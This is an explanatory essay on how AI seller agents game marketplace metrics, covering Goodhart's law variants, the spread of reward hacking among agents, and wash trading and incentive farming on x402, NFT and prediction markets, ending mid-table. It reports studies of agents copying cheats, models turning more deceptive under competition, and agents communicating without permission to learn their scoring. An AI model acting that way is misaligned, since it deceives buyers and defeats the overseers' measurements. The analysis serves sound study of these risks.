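Even a market operator owned by its users has to judge their welfare by a proxy, such as ratings, completed sales or reply times, and sellers' agents learn what raises it. One agent gaming the proxy may do little harm, but a thousand will find more of its weak points and copy one another's tricks. In some markets, though, having many agents also makes lying pointless.

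### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of the law. All four can affect an operator that wants to rank the best lamp sellers first in its results.

The regressional form comes from noise. If the operator promotes the sellers with the highest ratings after ten sales, some will be good and others lucky, and as a group they will do worse on their next ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. This form is the easiest to correct, because an operator that knows how noisy ten ratings are can discount them.

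In the extremal form, a real relationship breaks down outside the range where people observed it, so no one can tell from the old data where it ends. Sellers who reply within an hour may well give better service than those who take a day. But if the operator ranks sellers by reply time, the winners will be agents that answer in a twentieth of a second because they don't check whether the item is in stock.

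The causal form results from the operator's own intervention, so it can occur even when nobody cheats. For example, careful sellers post more photos, so the number of photos predicts good service. If the operator then generates ten photos for every listing, service stays the same and the number of photos no longer predicts it.

In adversarial Goodhart, other agents game the metric to serve their own goals. A seller with a stock of dim lamps may fill the listing with whatever words the ranking favours. Sometimes the operator creates the motive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a perhaps apocryphal story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a marketplace pays $1 for each report of a faulty listing, agents could post faulty listings in order to report them. A discount for noise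 doesn't help here, because it assumes that errors fall on sellers at random.

### When a high score is bad news

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric M as the sum of the goal G and an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

The operator sees only M and keeps the candidates who score highest. How much this helps depends on how often very large errors occur.

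If quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of a seller's lead in score reflects higher quality. A seller who scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better than average, and one who scores 8 points above is expected to be 4 points better. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and a higher score still predicts higher quality.

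Normally distributed errors do limited harm because huge ones almost never happen. An error of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three. Under a power law, which has a much heavier tail, an error twice as large may be only about six times rarer. If errors follow a power law and quality has an upper limit, extreme scores come mostly from extreme errors.

In a crude example, the quality of 10,000 sellers is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each seller's score equals its quality, except that ten sellers have found a way to add 20 points to theirs.

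| Sellers the operator promotes | Average quality if the ten are a random sample | Average quality if the ten are among the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Top 1,000 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Top 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version of the random case. When quality has a maximum and an independent error follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the average quality of the selected sellers, then lowers it back to the average for all sellers. Along the way, higher scores become a sign of lower quality. A poor seller needs a larger error than a good one to clear the same bar, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the larger the average overshoot. Few poor sellers clear the bar, but those who do tend to get the highest scores. With the tail described above and a bar of 11, sellers of quality 9 who clear it score 12.3 on average, while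 those of quality 3 score 16.3.

They also derive a rough limit on selection when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between metric and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be harmful. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much looser for normally distributed errors. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, because a few sellers are far better than the rest, top scores remain an excellent guide to quality.

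In a market, a score's error may well depend on quality, since sellers with the worst lamps gain most from faking a score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two are independent and work out two cases. If both are normally distributed, raising the bar still raises average quality without limit, as long as quality varies more than the error. In their heavy-tailed example, low quality makes large errors more likely, and raising the bar drives average quality toward zero, its minimum. For a high bar m, average quality is proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where b is larger for thinner tails. Raising the bar tenfold divides average quality by 100 if b is 3 and by 1,000 if b is 4.

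Thinner tails are worse in this example, the opposite of the usual pattern, because when large errors are rarer, only the very worst sellers produce them. This is a single constructed case, but it gives an operator a reason to check who makes the large errors as well as how large they are.

### A thousand searches for a loophole

A wider search does harm when some actions increase the score's error, because it is more likely to find those actions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which the score is too high by the same amount for every option. The score still ranks the options correctly, so picking the best of a thousand is safe.

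Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit, and each agent makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is 1 − 0.999^(5n).

| Agents | Chance that at least one finds the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

An operator that tests its metric with ten agents will probably miss an exploit that at least one agent is almost certain to find once the market opens to many more.

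Agents that run on the same model will often try the same things, which lowers the odds that any of them finds an exploit. If 1,000 agents make 5,000 attempts but try only 200 different ideas, the chance of success falls to 18%. But each idea is then tried 25 times on average, so an exploit that works has many users from the start.

If the 1,000 agents try to game the metric independently, about five succeed. If each of those can improve only its own listing, the metric still works for the rest, unless they copy the method.

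### How an exploit spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each coding agent a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by using a trick the instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's trick marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If the other 995 sellers' agents copied at that rate, a trick discovered by five agents would end up being used by about 940.

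Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread, and the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. In a market, a place at the top of the results could act like the "accepted" label, and anyone can read rivals' listings.

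Models differ a good deal in how much they copy cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the trick and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that most readily picked up cheating from a shared memory. Copying may also be weaker in a market, because a good lamp seller can score well honestly, while Vaid's task made honest success impossible.

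Imitation can make a metric less reliable even if nobody cheats. In *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model ranked documents for 20 rounds. In each round, about 29% of the lower-ranked documents were rewritten to take on features of the top tenth, under instructions to keep the facts unchanged. In all six subject areas, resemblance to the winners became a weaker sign of quality. For retail documents the correlation fell from 0.11 to 0.063, but it stayed about the same when documents were rewritten towards random targets instead. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. Readers there were no worse off, but the ranking became less useful for telling good documents from bad ones.

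### Selection without intent

A market can also favour gaming when no agent is trying to game anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their standing instructions answered arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions took its place.

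One market paid agents 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and charged 1 unit per token (a short piece of text). At first the agents used 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and ran through its starting balance of 1,000 in about five rounds. Agents that wrote less lasted longer. After 25 rounds, the average answer had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had dropped from 37% to 10% because models calculate better when they write out the steps. Nobody had told the agents how the market paid them. In a market that fined wrong answers instead, accuracy rose to 94%. Without any selection, accuracy ended at 67%, so random changes to the agents' instructions don't explain the drop to 10%.

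Developers apply stronger selection when they train a model on whatever wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning version and, in one method, also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the trained models' output for falsehoods. The table shows results for the method that used comments.

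| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive output, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou's headline result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales increase means winning 56.3% of contests instead of half. The rise in deception is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which would still add 3,200 on a site with a million listings.

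Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion wasn't limited to the simulated audience. But deception and success didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in success, and Llama's posts won more often while becoming more accurate.

### Arms races and rings

Competition can pressure agents into gaming a metric. Suppose two equally good sellers compete for a top place worth $5, and either can spend $2 to inflate its score. If neither does, each wins the place half the time and earns $2.50 on average. If only one does, it earns $3 and the other gets nothing. If both do, each earns 50 cents on average. Each seller does better by inflating its score whatever the other does, so both pay the $2, and the ranking is no more informative than before.

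Instructions to be honest don't reliably stop competing agents from lying. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote product listings in competition with one another. Fabrication rates under competitive pressure were 63–80%, even when the models were told to be honest. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents could revise their strategies after competing for contracts. When the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model lied more after revising, and its win rate rose from 12% to 56%. All the models had already lied in most contests before revising, so this one seems to have learned to lie more effectively.

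Agents that work together can game measures that no single agent could game alone. If a seller averages 3 stars from 100 ratings, one false five-star rating raises the average by only 0.02, but a ring of 100 accounts can raise it to 4. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that a large group of agents had communicated without permission and had apparently tried to learn how they were being scored in their evaluation. Agents don't always need to communicate to coordinate, since in Pinter's model their expectations of one another can be enough.

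Rings of false accounts are cheap to run where trades are small. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 million payments by agents that came to $6.1 million, or about 9 cents each. At that price, a ranking by volume is easy to inflate. The paper instead rated each provider by tracing payments outwards from accounts the buyer already trusted. False accounts can't improve a provider's rating by paying one another unless they get a link to that trusted network. In simulated attacks, this rating was about 23 times harder to manipulate than a standard method based on similar buyers' choices.

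### Effort that nobody measures

An honest agent can also undermine a proxy's purpose by working on what the proxy measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1991 with a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a stronger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others.

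Suppose an operator can measure how fast a seller's agent replies, but not how accurately it describes the goods. Leaving aside the risk that a noisy measure imposes on the agent, the best bonus for speed is:

B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value of an extra unit of effort on speed, B₂ is the value of an extra unit on accuracy, and k is how much effort on accuracy each extra unit on speed displaces. If B₁ is 5, B₂ is 4 and k is ½, the best bonus is 3. If B₁ is still 5 but B₂ is 6 and k is 1, the formula gives −1, so the operator should pay no bonus for speed and might discourage it.

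The result depends on agents doing some unmeasured work without a reward. People may do it out of pride or habit, and software may do it because it is instructed to. Holmström and Milgrom used the model to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job. This solution works less well in a large market, because agents that keep doing unrewarded work earn less than those that don't and are more likely to disappear. In the simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy collapsed this way even though no agent chose to neglect it.

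### Making the test harder to game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a two-step game. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then changes their own data if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of making the change. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. If it selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

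The institution can prepare for faked scores by raising the bar. Suppose a marketplace wants to give a badge to sellers who deserve a score of at least 60. The badge is worth $15 to a seller, and faking a point costs $1. With the bar at 60, sellers who deserve more than 45 will fake enough points to get the badge. With the bar at 75, reaching it is worthwhile only for sellers who deserve at least 60, so the badge goes to the right sellers again. But a seller who deserves 62 now has to spend $13 on fake points, and one who refuses to fake loses the badge.

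*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that this cost is unavoidable in a broad class of cases. If an institution classifies more accurately than it could with the best rule that ignores gaming, deserving people must pay more on average to be accepted. The paper also shows that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the cost. If a small seller without good software pays $2 per fake point, it can afford only 7.5 points. A small seller who deserves 65 then loses the badge, while a large seller who deserves 61 keeps it. An operator might therefore prefer a bar between 60 and 75 and accept some undeserved badges.

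Keeping the rule secret is unreliable because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. One agent can find a pass mark on a 1,000-point scale in ten tries by halving the range each time. A thousand agents that submit different scores and compare results can find it in a single round.

Penalties can also hurt honest sellers. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and each round a seller's rating falls by its complaint rate and recovers a tenth of the distance to a perfect 1. An honest seller's rating then settles at 0.5, where the two changes cancel. Yang and colleagues propose ignoring complaints below a tolerance level slightly above the normal rate of mistakes, so that the honest seller keeps a perfect rating. The tolerance also lets a little lying go unpenalised. In their tests, telling the models about the penalty wasn't enough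 to change their behaviour, but they became more honest when a note prompted them to reconsider after their rating fell.

### Where more agents help

In large auctions, the number of traders can protect the operator's measure. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams studied double auctions in which all trades happen at one price. They proved in 1994 that, with m traders on each side and independent private values, the amount by which traders misreport in equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. The share of the possible surplus that is lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/m², so having ten times as many traders cuts the upper limit on that share to a hundredth of its previous value.

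In a large market, competition near the cut-off discourages buyers from bidding below their values. If 1,000 buyers value a lamp at anything from $0 to $40, their values are about 4 cents apart. A buyer near the cut-off who bids 50 cents too little falls behind about a dozen others and may lose the lamp, while barely lowering the price. With ten buyers, the values are $4 apart, and a buyer who underbids by 50 cents would probably still get the lamp. This protection assumes that traders decide separately. If all 1,000 buyers use the same model and it bids 20% below their values, none of them falls behind the others, and together they push down the price without any agreement.

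Rivals may also expose cheats. A seller who loses a sale to a lamp falsely labelled waterproof has a reason to report it, and probably knows enough about lamps to spot the lie. If each of 500 independent rivals has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99.3%, the same as the chance that the 1,000 agents found their exploit. Some sellers will file false reports to hurt a competitor, so somebody has to check the reports.

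In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These agents had no sales at stake, and sellers who profit from a trick may be harder to deter.

### Which metrics numbers protect

| Metric | Likely effect of more agents |
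|---|---|
| Price in a large auction | Protects it, if agents bid independently, because a false bid hardly moves the price and can lose the trade |
| Product claims that rivals can check | Protects them, if the operator acts on reports |
| Average rating from verified buyers | Protects it from a lone liar, but not from a large ring |
| Place among the top scores | Endangers it, because the largest errors win and others copy them |
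| Bonus for each sale | Endangers it, because any agent can collect by trading with itself (wash trading) |
| Pass mark or quota | Endangers it, because agents do just enough to qualify (bunching) |

The safest metrics are those where a lie hurts the liar or a rival who can prove it. When an operator pays a bonus for every sale out of its own funds, a false sale costs other sellers nothing, so they have more reason to copy it than to report it. Paying the bonuses from a fixed monthly pool would give honest sellers a reason to report false sales, since each one would shrink their share. But it would also tempt them to invent sales if their reports went unanswered, so a quick response matters. In Vaid's teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a trick that nobody had yet accepted, but 82% did when the same warning came after the system had accepted it.

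## Transaction volume as a target: wash trading and incentive farming

Operators reward sales partly because sales are easy to count. An operator can read its volume, the number or total value of its trades, from its payment records and compare it with last month's or a rival's. Investors also like to see volume rise. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, presented a running total of 138.5 million payments as a sign that payments by AI agents were growing rapidly.

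Volume doesn't measure welfare even when every trade is genuine. Selling the lamp once at $25 adds $25 to volume and $12 to total surplus. If the lamp instead passes through four dealers on its way to the same buyer, at about $25 each time, volume is about $125, but total surplus is still $12, minus the value of the dealers' time. The dealers may have been useful if the owner couldn't have found the buyer alone, but volume is the same whether or not they were. If an agent later matches owners and buyers directly, volume falls by 80% and people are better off.

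### How an agent pays with x402

The best-documented case is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase built to let software make payments on the web, often of a cent or less. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how a payment works. An agent requests data, and the seller's server replies with a price and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger.

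The ledger shows that one wallet (an account on the blockchain) paid another, but not whether an agent made the request, whether the seller delivered anything, or whether one person owns both wallets. The facilitator pays the ledger's processing fee, known as gas. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 136.7 million x402 payments in 280 days on Base, the main blockchain for x402. It estimates that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $355,583 in gas, or a quarter of a cent per payment, and the facilitators would pay most or all of it.

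### From $24 million to $1.6 million

Bloomberg reported that agents had made $24 million of payments in 30 days, a figure from the protocol's own website. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compared this with data from Allium, a blockchain indexing company, which showed about $3 million for the same period. Filtering out wash trades (trades with oneself or a confederate to create the appearance of activity) cut Allium's figure to $1.6 million.

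The first drop happened before anyone had removed a suspicious payment, so it must come from differences in what the two sources counted. Such differences can be large. Ling and colleagues found $44.1 million of payments on Base through known facilitators. Counting every transfer with the same technical form gives $772 million, and counting every USDC transfer sent from any address that ever relayed one gives $42.3 billion.

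The $24 million figure covered 30 days, but it also seems to have stayed in use after it was out of date. *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) repeated it in July 2026, along with a count of 75 million payments a month. Ling and colleagues found only about 4.4 million a month on Base in the first half of 2026. Such slowdowns are hard to see in running totals, which can never fall. If Ishtiaque's total of 138.5 million payments is comparable with Ling and colleagues' total, fewer than 2 million of those payments came in the three months after Ling and colleagues' data ended.

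The second drop comes from a filter by the analytics firm Artemis, which flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or send money in a circle. Artemis keeps the exact rules secret so that cheats can't work around them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. *x402 on Polygon* (Jun, 2026) examined a surge that the filter had mostly counted as real. In the second half of January, 30 new wallets made 92% of 2.1 million payments on the Polygon blockchain. Nearly all the payments were for exactly one cent and went to the same address, and the activity largely stopped on 1 February.

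Those 30 wallets may have been inflating the count. Doing so would have required less than $20,000 in payments, much of it recoverable if the wallets and the recipient had the same owner. But the recipient sells data to agents, and a real customer collecting data on a schedule would look the same. Identical trades at all hours are normal among agents, though they would be suspicious on a stock exchange.

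### What the other filters keep and discard

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis by the blockchain-monitoring company TRM, examines 198.9 million payments totaling $52.7 million on three blockchains from May 2025 to September 2026. Three screens for genuine commerce leave $25.6 million, about half. Of that, an estimated 7.5% (about $1.9 million) came from agents rather than ordinary scripts under a permissive test, and 0.6% (about $150,000) under a strict one.

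| TRM's rule | Could wrongly remove | Could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Remove wallets that pay themselves | Very little | Two wallets with one owner |
| Remove bulk flows from one or two payers | A company that buys most of a seller's output | The same money split among several wallets |
| Remove sellers with fewer than ten buyers | A new or specialised seller | A seller with ten false buyers |
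| Permissive test: payments vary and average under $1 | An agent that buys one service at a fixed price | A script that varies its payments |
| Strict test: also active for months, and either registered as an agent or paying several sellers | A new agent | A long-running script with two suppliers |

The requirement that payments vary strongly affects the results of the agent tests. Hodge acknowledges that it may exclude many real agents, since an agent that does one job may pay the same price all year. The 0.6% and 7.5% figures therefore depend on two definitions of an agent, and the true share could lie outside that range.

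x402station (2026) publishes the thresholds for another filter. The filter flags a service that reports at least 1,000 calls from one or two payers, reports at least 20,000 calls per payer, or reports payments while failing to respond properly. A seller that makes 999 calls from its own wallet therefore passes. In July 2026 the filter flagged only 13.4% of calls, although 93% of the services with any reported use had no more than two payers.

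Ling and colleagues check whether money leaves the group of wallets that supplied it, a test that is harder to pass cheaply. They link wallets mainly by tracing who first funded them, then sort the payments into three categories.

| Payments on Base | Share of count | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Provably fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or no money leaves the group | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group | 64% | 17% |
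| Other: the recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15% | 29% |

Most of the first group's count comes from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. In the largest internal group, one funder sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the funder, all but $6,917.

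A company that holds wallets for its customers could produce a similar pattern, so Ling and colleagues don't call the internal payments fake. They conclude that genuine payments totaled between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments from the third group that reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue, while the upper figure counts everything they couldn't prove fictitious. The lower figure is about $20,000 per 30 days. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) separately estimated a minimum and got a similar result, tracing $32,900 to known sellers on Base in a 30-day period to October.

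Most of these publishers have something to sell. TRM sells compliance monitoring, and Hodge concludes that agent commerce will need it. x402station charges for its verdicts on individual services. Levine is a partner in a cryptocurrency investment fund and argues that the infrastructure matters more than the current $1.6 million. But an investor in the field has little to gain from understating its size, so I trust that small figure more because it comes from one.

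### How much fake volume a reward buys

Incentive farming is doing something only to collect the reward for doing it. Suppose an operator pays a reward of r for each dollar of volume, and each dollar of self-trading costs c in fees, gas and tied-up capital. A farmer who owns both accounts gets the price back, so self-trading is profitable whenever r is greater than c. If r never changes, there is no limit to how much the farmer can profitably self-trade.

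A fixed pool creates a limit. Let R be the pool, v one farmer's volume and V everyone's. If the operator shares the pool in proportion to volume, the farmer's profit is:

R × v/V − c × v

Another dollar of volume raises the farmer's reward by R(V − v)/V². The farmer therefore keeps trading until that equals c. If there are n identical farmers and no honest traders, each has v = V/n, and solving for V gives the fake volume in equilibrium:

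V = R(n − 1)/(nc)

Gordon Tullock published the same model in 1980 to explain how much lobbyists would spend to win a favour from government. With a pool of $1 million and a cost of 0.5%, it gives:

| Farmers | Fake volume | Total cost to farmers | Profit per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $180 million | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $199.8 million | $999,000 | $1 |

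Honest trade displaces some of the fake volume. If honest volume is G, the first fake dollar earns about R/G, so farming starts only when G is below R/c, which is $200 million here. With $50 million of honest volume, fake volume approaches $150 million as the number of farmers grows.

If the 0.5% is the operator's own fee, the operator gets back $999,000 of the $1 million it gave to a thousand farmers. It can then report nearly $200 million of extra volume at almost no expense, so it has little reason to investigate. An operator that trades with itself pays the fee to itself, which brings c close to zero.

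### Exchanges that inflated their own volume

Cryptocurrency exchanges had a reason to wash trade, because websites ranked them by volume. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied 29 exchanges over four months of 2019. People tend to trade round amounts, such as exactly one bitcoin, while programs that generate fake trades often don't. The paper took the normal ratio of unrounded to round trades from regulated exchanges and counted unrounded trades above that ratio on other exchanges as fake. By this measure, fake trades averaged 77.5% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. The paper found little sign of wash trading on regulated ones.

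Faking 70% of its reported volume moved an exchange up 46 places in the rankings. After the study circulated, several ranking sites replaced volume with broader measures. The estimate assumes that honest customers of the two kinds of exchange round their trades in similar proportions, which Cong and colleagues tested in several ways. The method would be of little use for x402, where fake and genuine payments are both small and automatic, and often identical to each other.

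### NFT marketplaces that paid for trading

LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital tokens, often linked to a picture), opened in January 2022. It rewarded trading with its own tokens, which users could sell. As in the model, each user's share of the day's reward tokens equalled their share of the day's trading volume. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) reports that wash trading of NFTs peaked the day after LooksRare opened.

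*A Game of NFTs* (2022) describes a scheme in which two accounts traded the same NFT back and forth eight times in under an hour, for a total volume of about $19.3 million. They paid $388,000 in fees and gas (c, about 2% of the volume) and collected tokens worth $1.49 million (r, 7.7%), for a profit of $1.1 million. Because r is nearly four times c, the model predicts that more farmers will join.

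The same study attributes 85% of the volume on LooksRare, which rewarded trading with tokens, to wash trading. That volume was worth $3.3 billion. At OpenSea, which paid no such rewards, the share was 0.5%. Among the LooksRare schemes that claimed tokens, 80% made money, for a total of $417 million. When traders used wash trades to push up an NFT's price and then sold it to an outsider, only about half made a profit after fees. Farming rewards is safer because it doesn't require fooling a buyer.

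*Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts the fake share of volume even higher, at 94.5% for LooksRare and 84.2% for X2Y2, which also paid rewards. Its figure of 25.1% for OpenSea is hard to believe, because it rests on a total volume of 37 billion ether, worth tens of trillions of dollars. It also found that LooksRare's fake share fell from 98.2% to 69.5% over a year in which the marketplace cut its rewards in stages. That fits the model, though cryptocurrency prices also collapsed that year, which would have made the reward tokens less attractive.

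### Polymarket and a reward that didn't exist yet

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a particular event happens. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, estimate that wash trades made up nearly 25% of shares traded there up to October 2025. The weekly figure peaked at almost 60% in December 2024. Over the whole period, the estimate was 45% for sports markets and 3% for cryptocurrency markets.

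Their method gives each wallet a starting score from 0 to 1 for how consistently it closes the positions it opens. The wallet's final score is the average of two numbers: its starting score and the volume-weighted average of its trading partners' final scores. A professional dealer who closes every position starts at 1. If the dealer's customers average 0.2, the dealer ends at 0.6, below the cut-offs of 0.8 to 0.99. A ring of wallets that close every position and trade only with one another stays at 1.

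The method can still miss wash traders. One wallet sold 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times, but the algorithm didn't flag it, apparently because the wallet always kept some shares and so never closed its position. There is also no independent record of which trades were fake. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information, which is a good reason to separate it from other volume, even roughly.

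At the time, Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't check identities. It didn't reward volume, but many users expected it to issue a token and give it to past traders, as other platforms had done. That expectation alone may have been enough to attract farmers. They also chose the cheapest way to produce volume, which was to trade very low-priced shares. In one market on the Romanian election, where shares cost a fraction of a cent, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million, and the algorithm classed 98.5% of this volume as wash trading.

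### Paying agents by their sales

Virtuals, a platform where AI agents sell services to one another, has tried rewards based on sales. Its headline measure is "agentic GDP", which BlockEden.xyz (2026) put at $479 million in March 2026, compared with cumulative agent revenue of $1.16 million. The platform's target for the year is $3 billion in agentic GDP.

In February 2026, Virtuals began paying up to $1 million a month from its own revenue to agents that sell services (SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*). The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026) reports that some participants tried to manipulate the programme in its first round, and Virtuals introduced an "Agent Score" to deter them.

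In the second round, agents' transactions grew by 128% in two weeks, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026). The 3,421 participating agents brought in $2.8 million, and Virtuals paid out about $200,000, or 7 cents per dollar. At that rate, someone with two agents could have them buy from each other and collect about $70 for every $1,000 traded, less any fees. Farmers and genuine new customers would both raise sales, so either could explain the growth. For the third round, Virtuals planned to favour agents with many different buyers. Builders have to issue a token through Virtuals to qualify, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals unveils $1M/month incentive program for ACP-integrated builders* (2026), so the platform has its own stake in the programme.

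### Which responses work

Keeping rewards below fees is the most reliable defence against farming of the operator's own rewards. Suppose the operator takes $2 on each lamp sale and never refunds an account more than 80% of the fees it has paid. A fake sale then earns a refund of at most $1.60, so the farmer loses at least 40 cents on it, however many accounts they open. Raising fees without such a cap isn't enough. LooksRare raised its fees and limited its daily rewards, but *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) found that many users kept exploiting the system.

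A fee also discourages people who fake volume for a ranking or an expected token, though it may not stop them. The largest sustained fall in x402 payments on Base began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging for each payment. Some of the big groups of wallets shut down within days of that date, so the charge may not fully explain the fall.

**Counting distinct counterparties** stops two accounts from raising their score by trading back and forth, but new accounts are easy to create. The Polymarket wallet that escaped detection traded with 1,811 others, all created within 18 minutes. Counting groups of wallets with a common funder is better, though it can merge the separate customers of one wallet provider. Either count hurts an honest seller with three loyal clients. *ZAPs* (Girish, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a composite score, combined with tests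 for unusual behaviour, instead of raw volume or wallet counts. A farmer has to imitate more to raise a composite score, but honest users also find it harder to see what they will earn.

In the model, halving the reward pool halves the fake volume when there are no honest traders. A cap per account does much less, because a farmer can split the same volume among more accounts. Paying rewards a month late gives the operator time to find obvious fakes, such as the three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times. The operator has to use that time to check, because farmers may be willing to wait, as Polymarket's users were for a token that nobody had yet promised them.

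Caps, like equal budgets in fair division, work much better if the operator uses identity checks to find out which principal is behind each agent. The regulated exchanges in Cong and colleagues' study had to meet strict licensing rules, but they also faced severe penalties for manipulation, so their good record can't be credited to identity checks alone. Identity checks don't stop two friends with genuine documents from trading with each other to inflate volume. They also require honest users to give up some privacy and may exclude people without the right papers.

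**Paying for retained users.** A bonus for retained users can still reward farmers, because a script can run for as long as someone pays for it. Ling and colleagues found that 94% of the provably fictitious payers that lasted a week also lasted four weeks, compared with 59% of payers at services in the public catalogue. A retention bonus would therefore have favoured the fake payers. Keeping the bonus below the fees each user has paid is safer, because a fake customer then loses more money the longer it stays.

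## Distributional targets: thresholds, bunching and gaming

Sales volume doesn't show who made the sales. An operator that wants small sellers to survive, or poor buyers to pay no more than rich ones, has to set a target for how the market divides its gains. It might promise that sellers with monthly sales of $10,000 or less will make at least 30% of all sales. It might set a poverty line for the people who earn their living in the market, or allow at most a 5% difference between what two groups of buyers pay for the same product.

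These targets make up for a weakness of total surplus, which is the same however people share it, but each relies on a cut-off. Unlike with a continuous measure such as income, where every extra dollar counts, a dollar counts here only if it moves somebody across the line, and there may be an easy way across that helps nobody. Suppose a seller charges one group $25 for a lamp and another $28. The seller can meet the 5% cap by raising the lower price to $26.67, so the first group pays more and the second saves nothing.

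### Nine dollars and a poverty line

Suppose four people have weekly incomes of $40, $70, $94 and $97, the poverty line is $100, and the operator has $9 to give away. If the target is the headcount, the number of people with incomes below the line, the best plan is to give $6 to the third person and $3 to the fourth. This halves the headcount, but the person on $40 gets nothing.

| | Before | Lift the two nearest the line | Give all $9 to the poorest |
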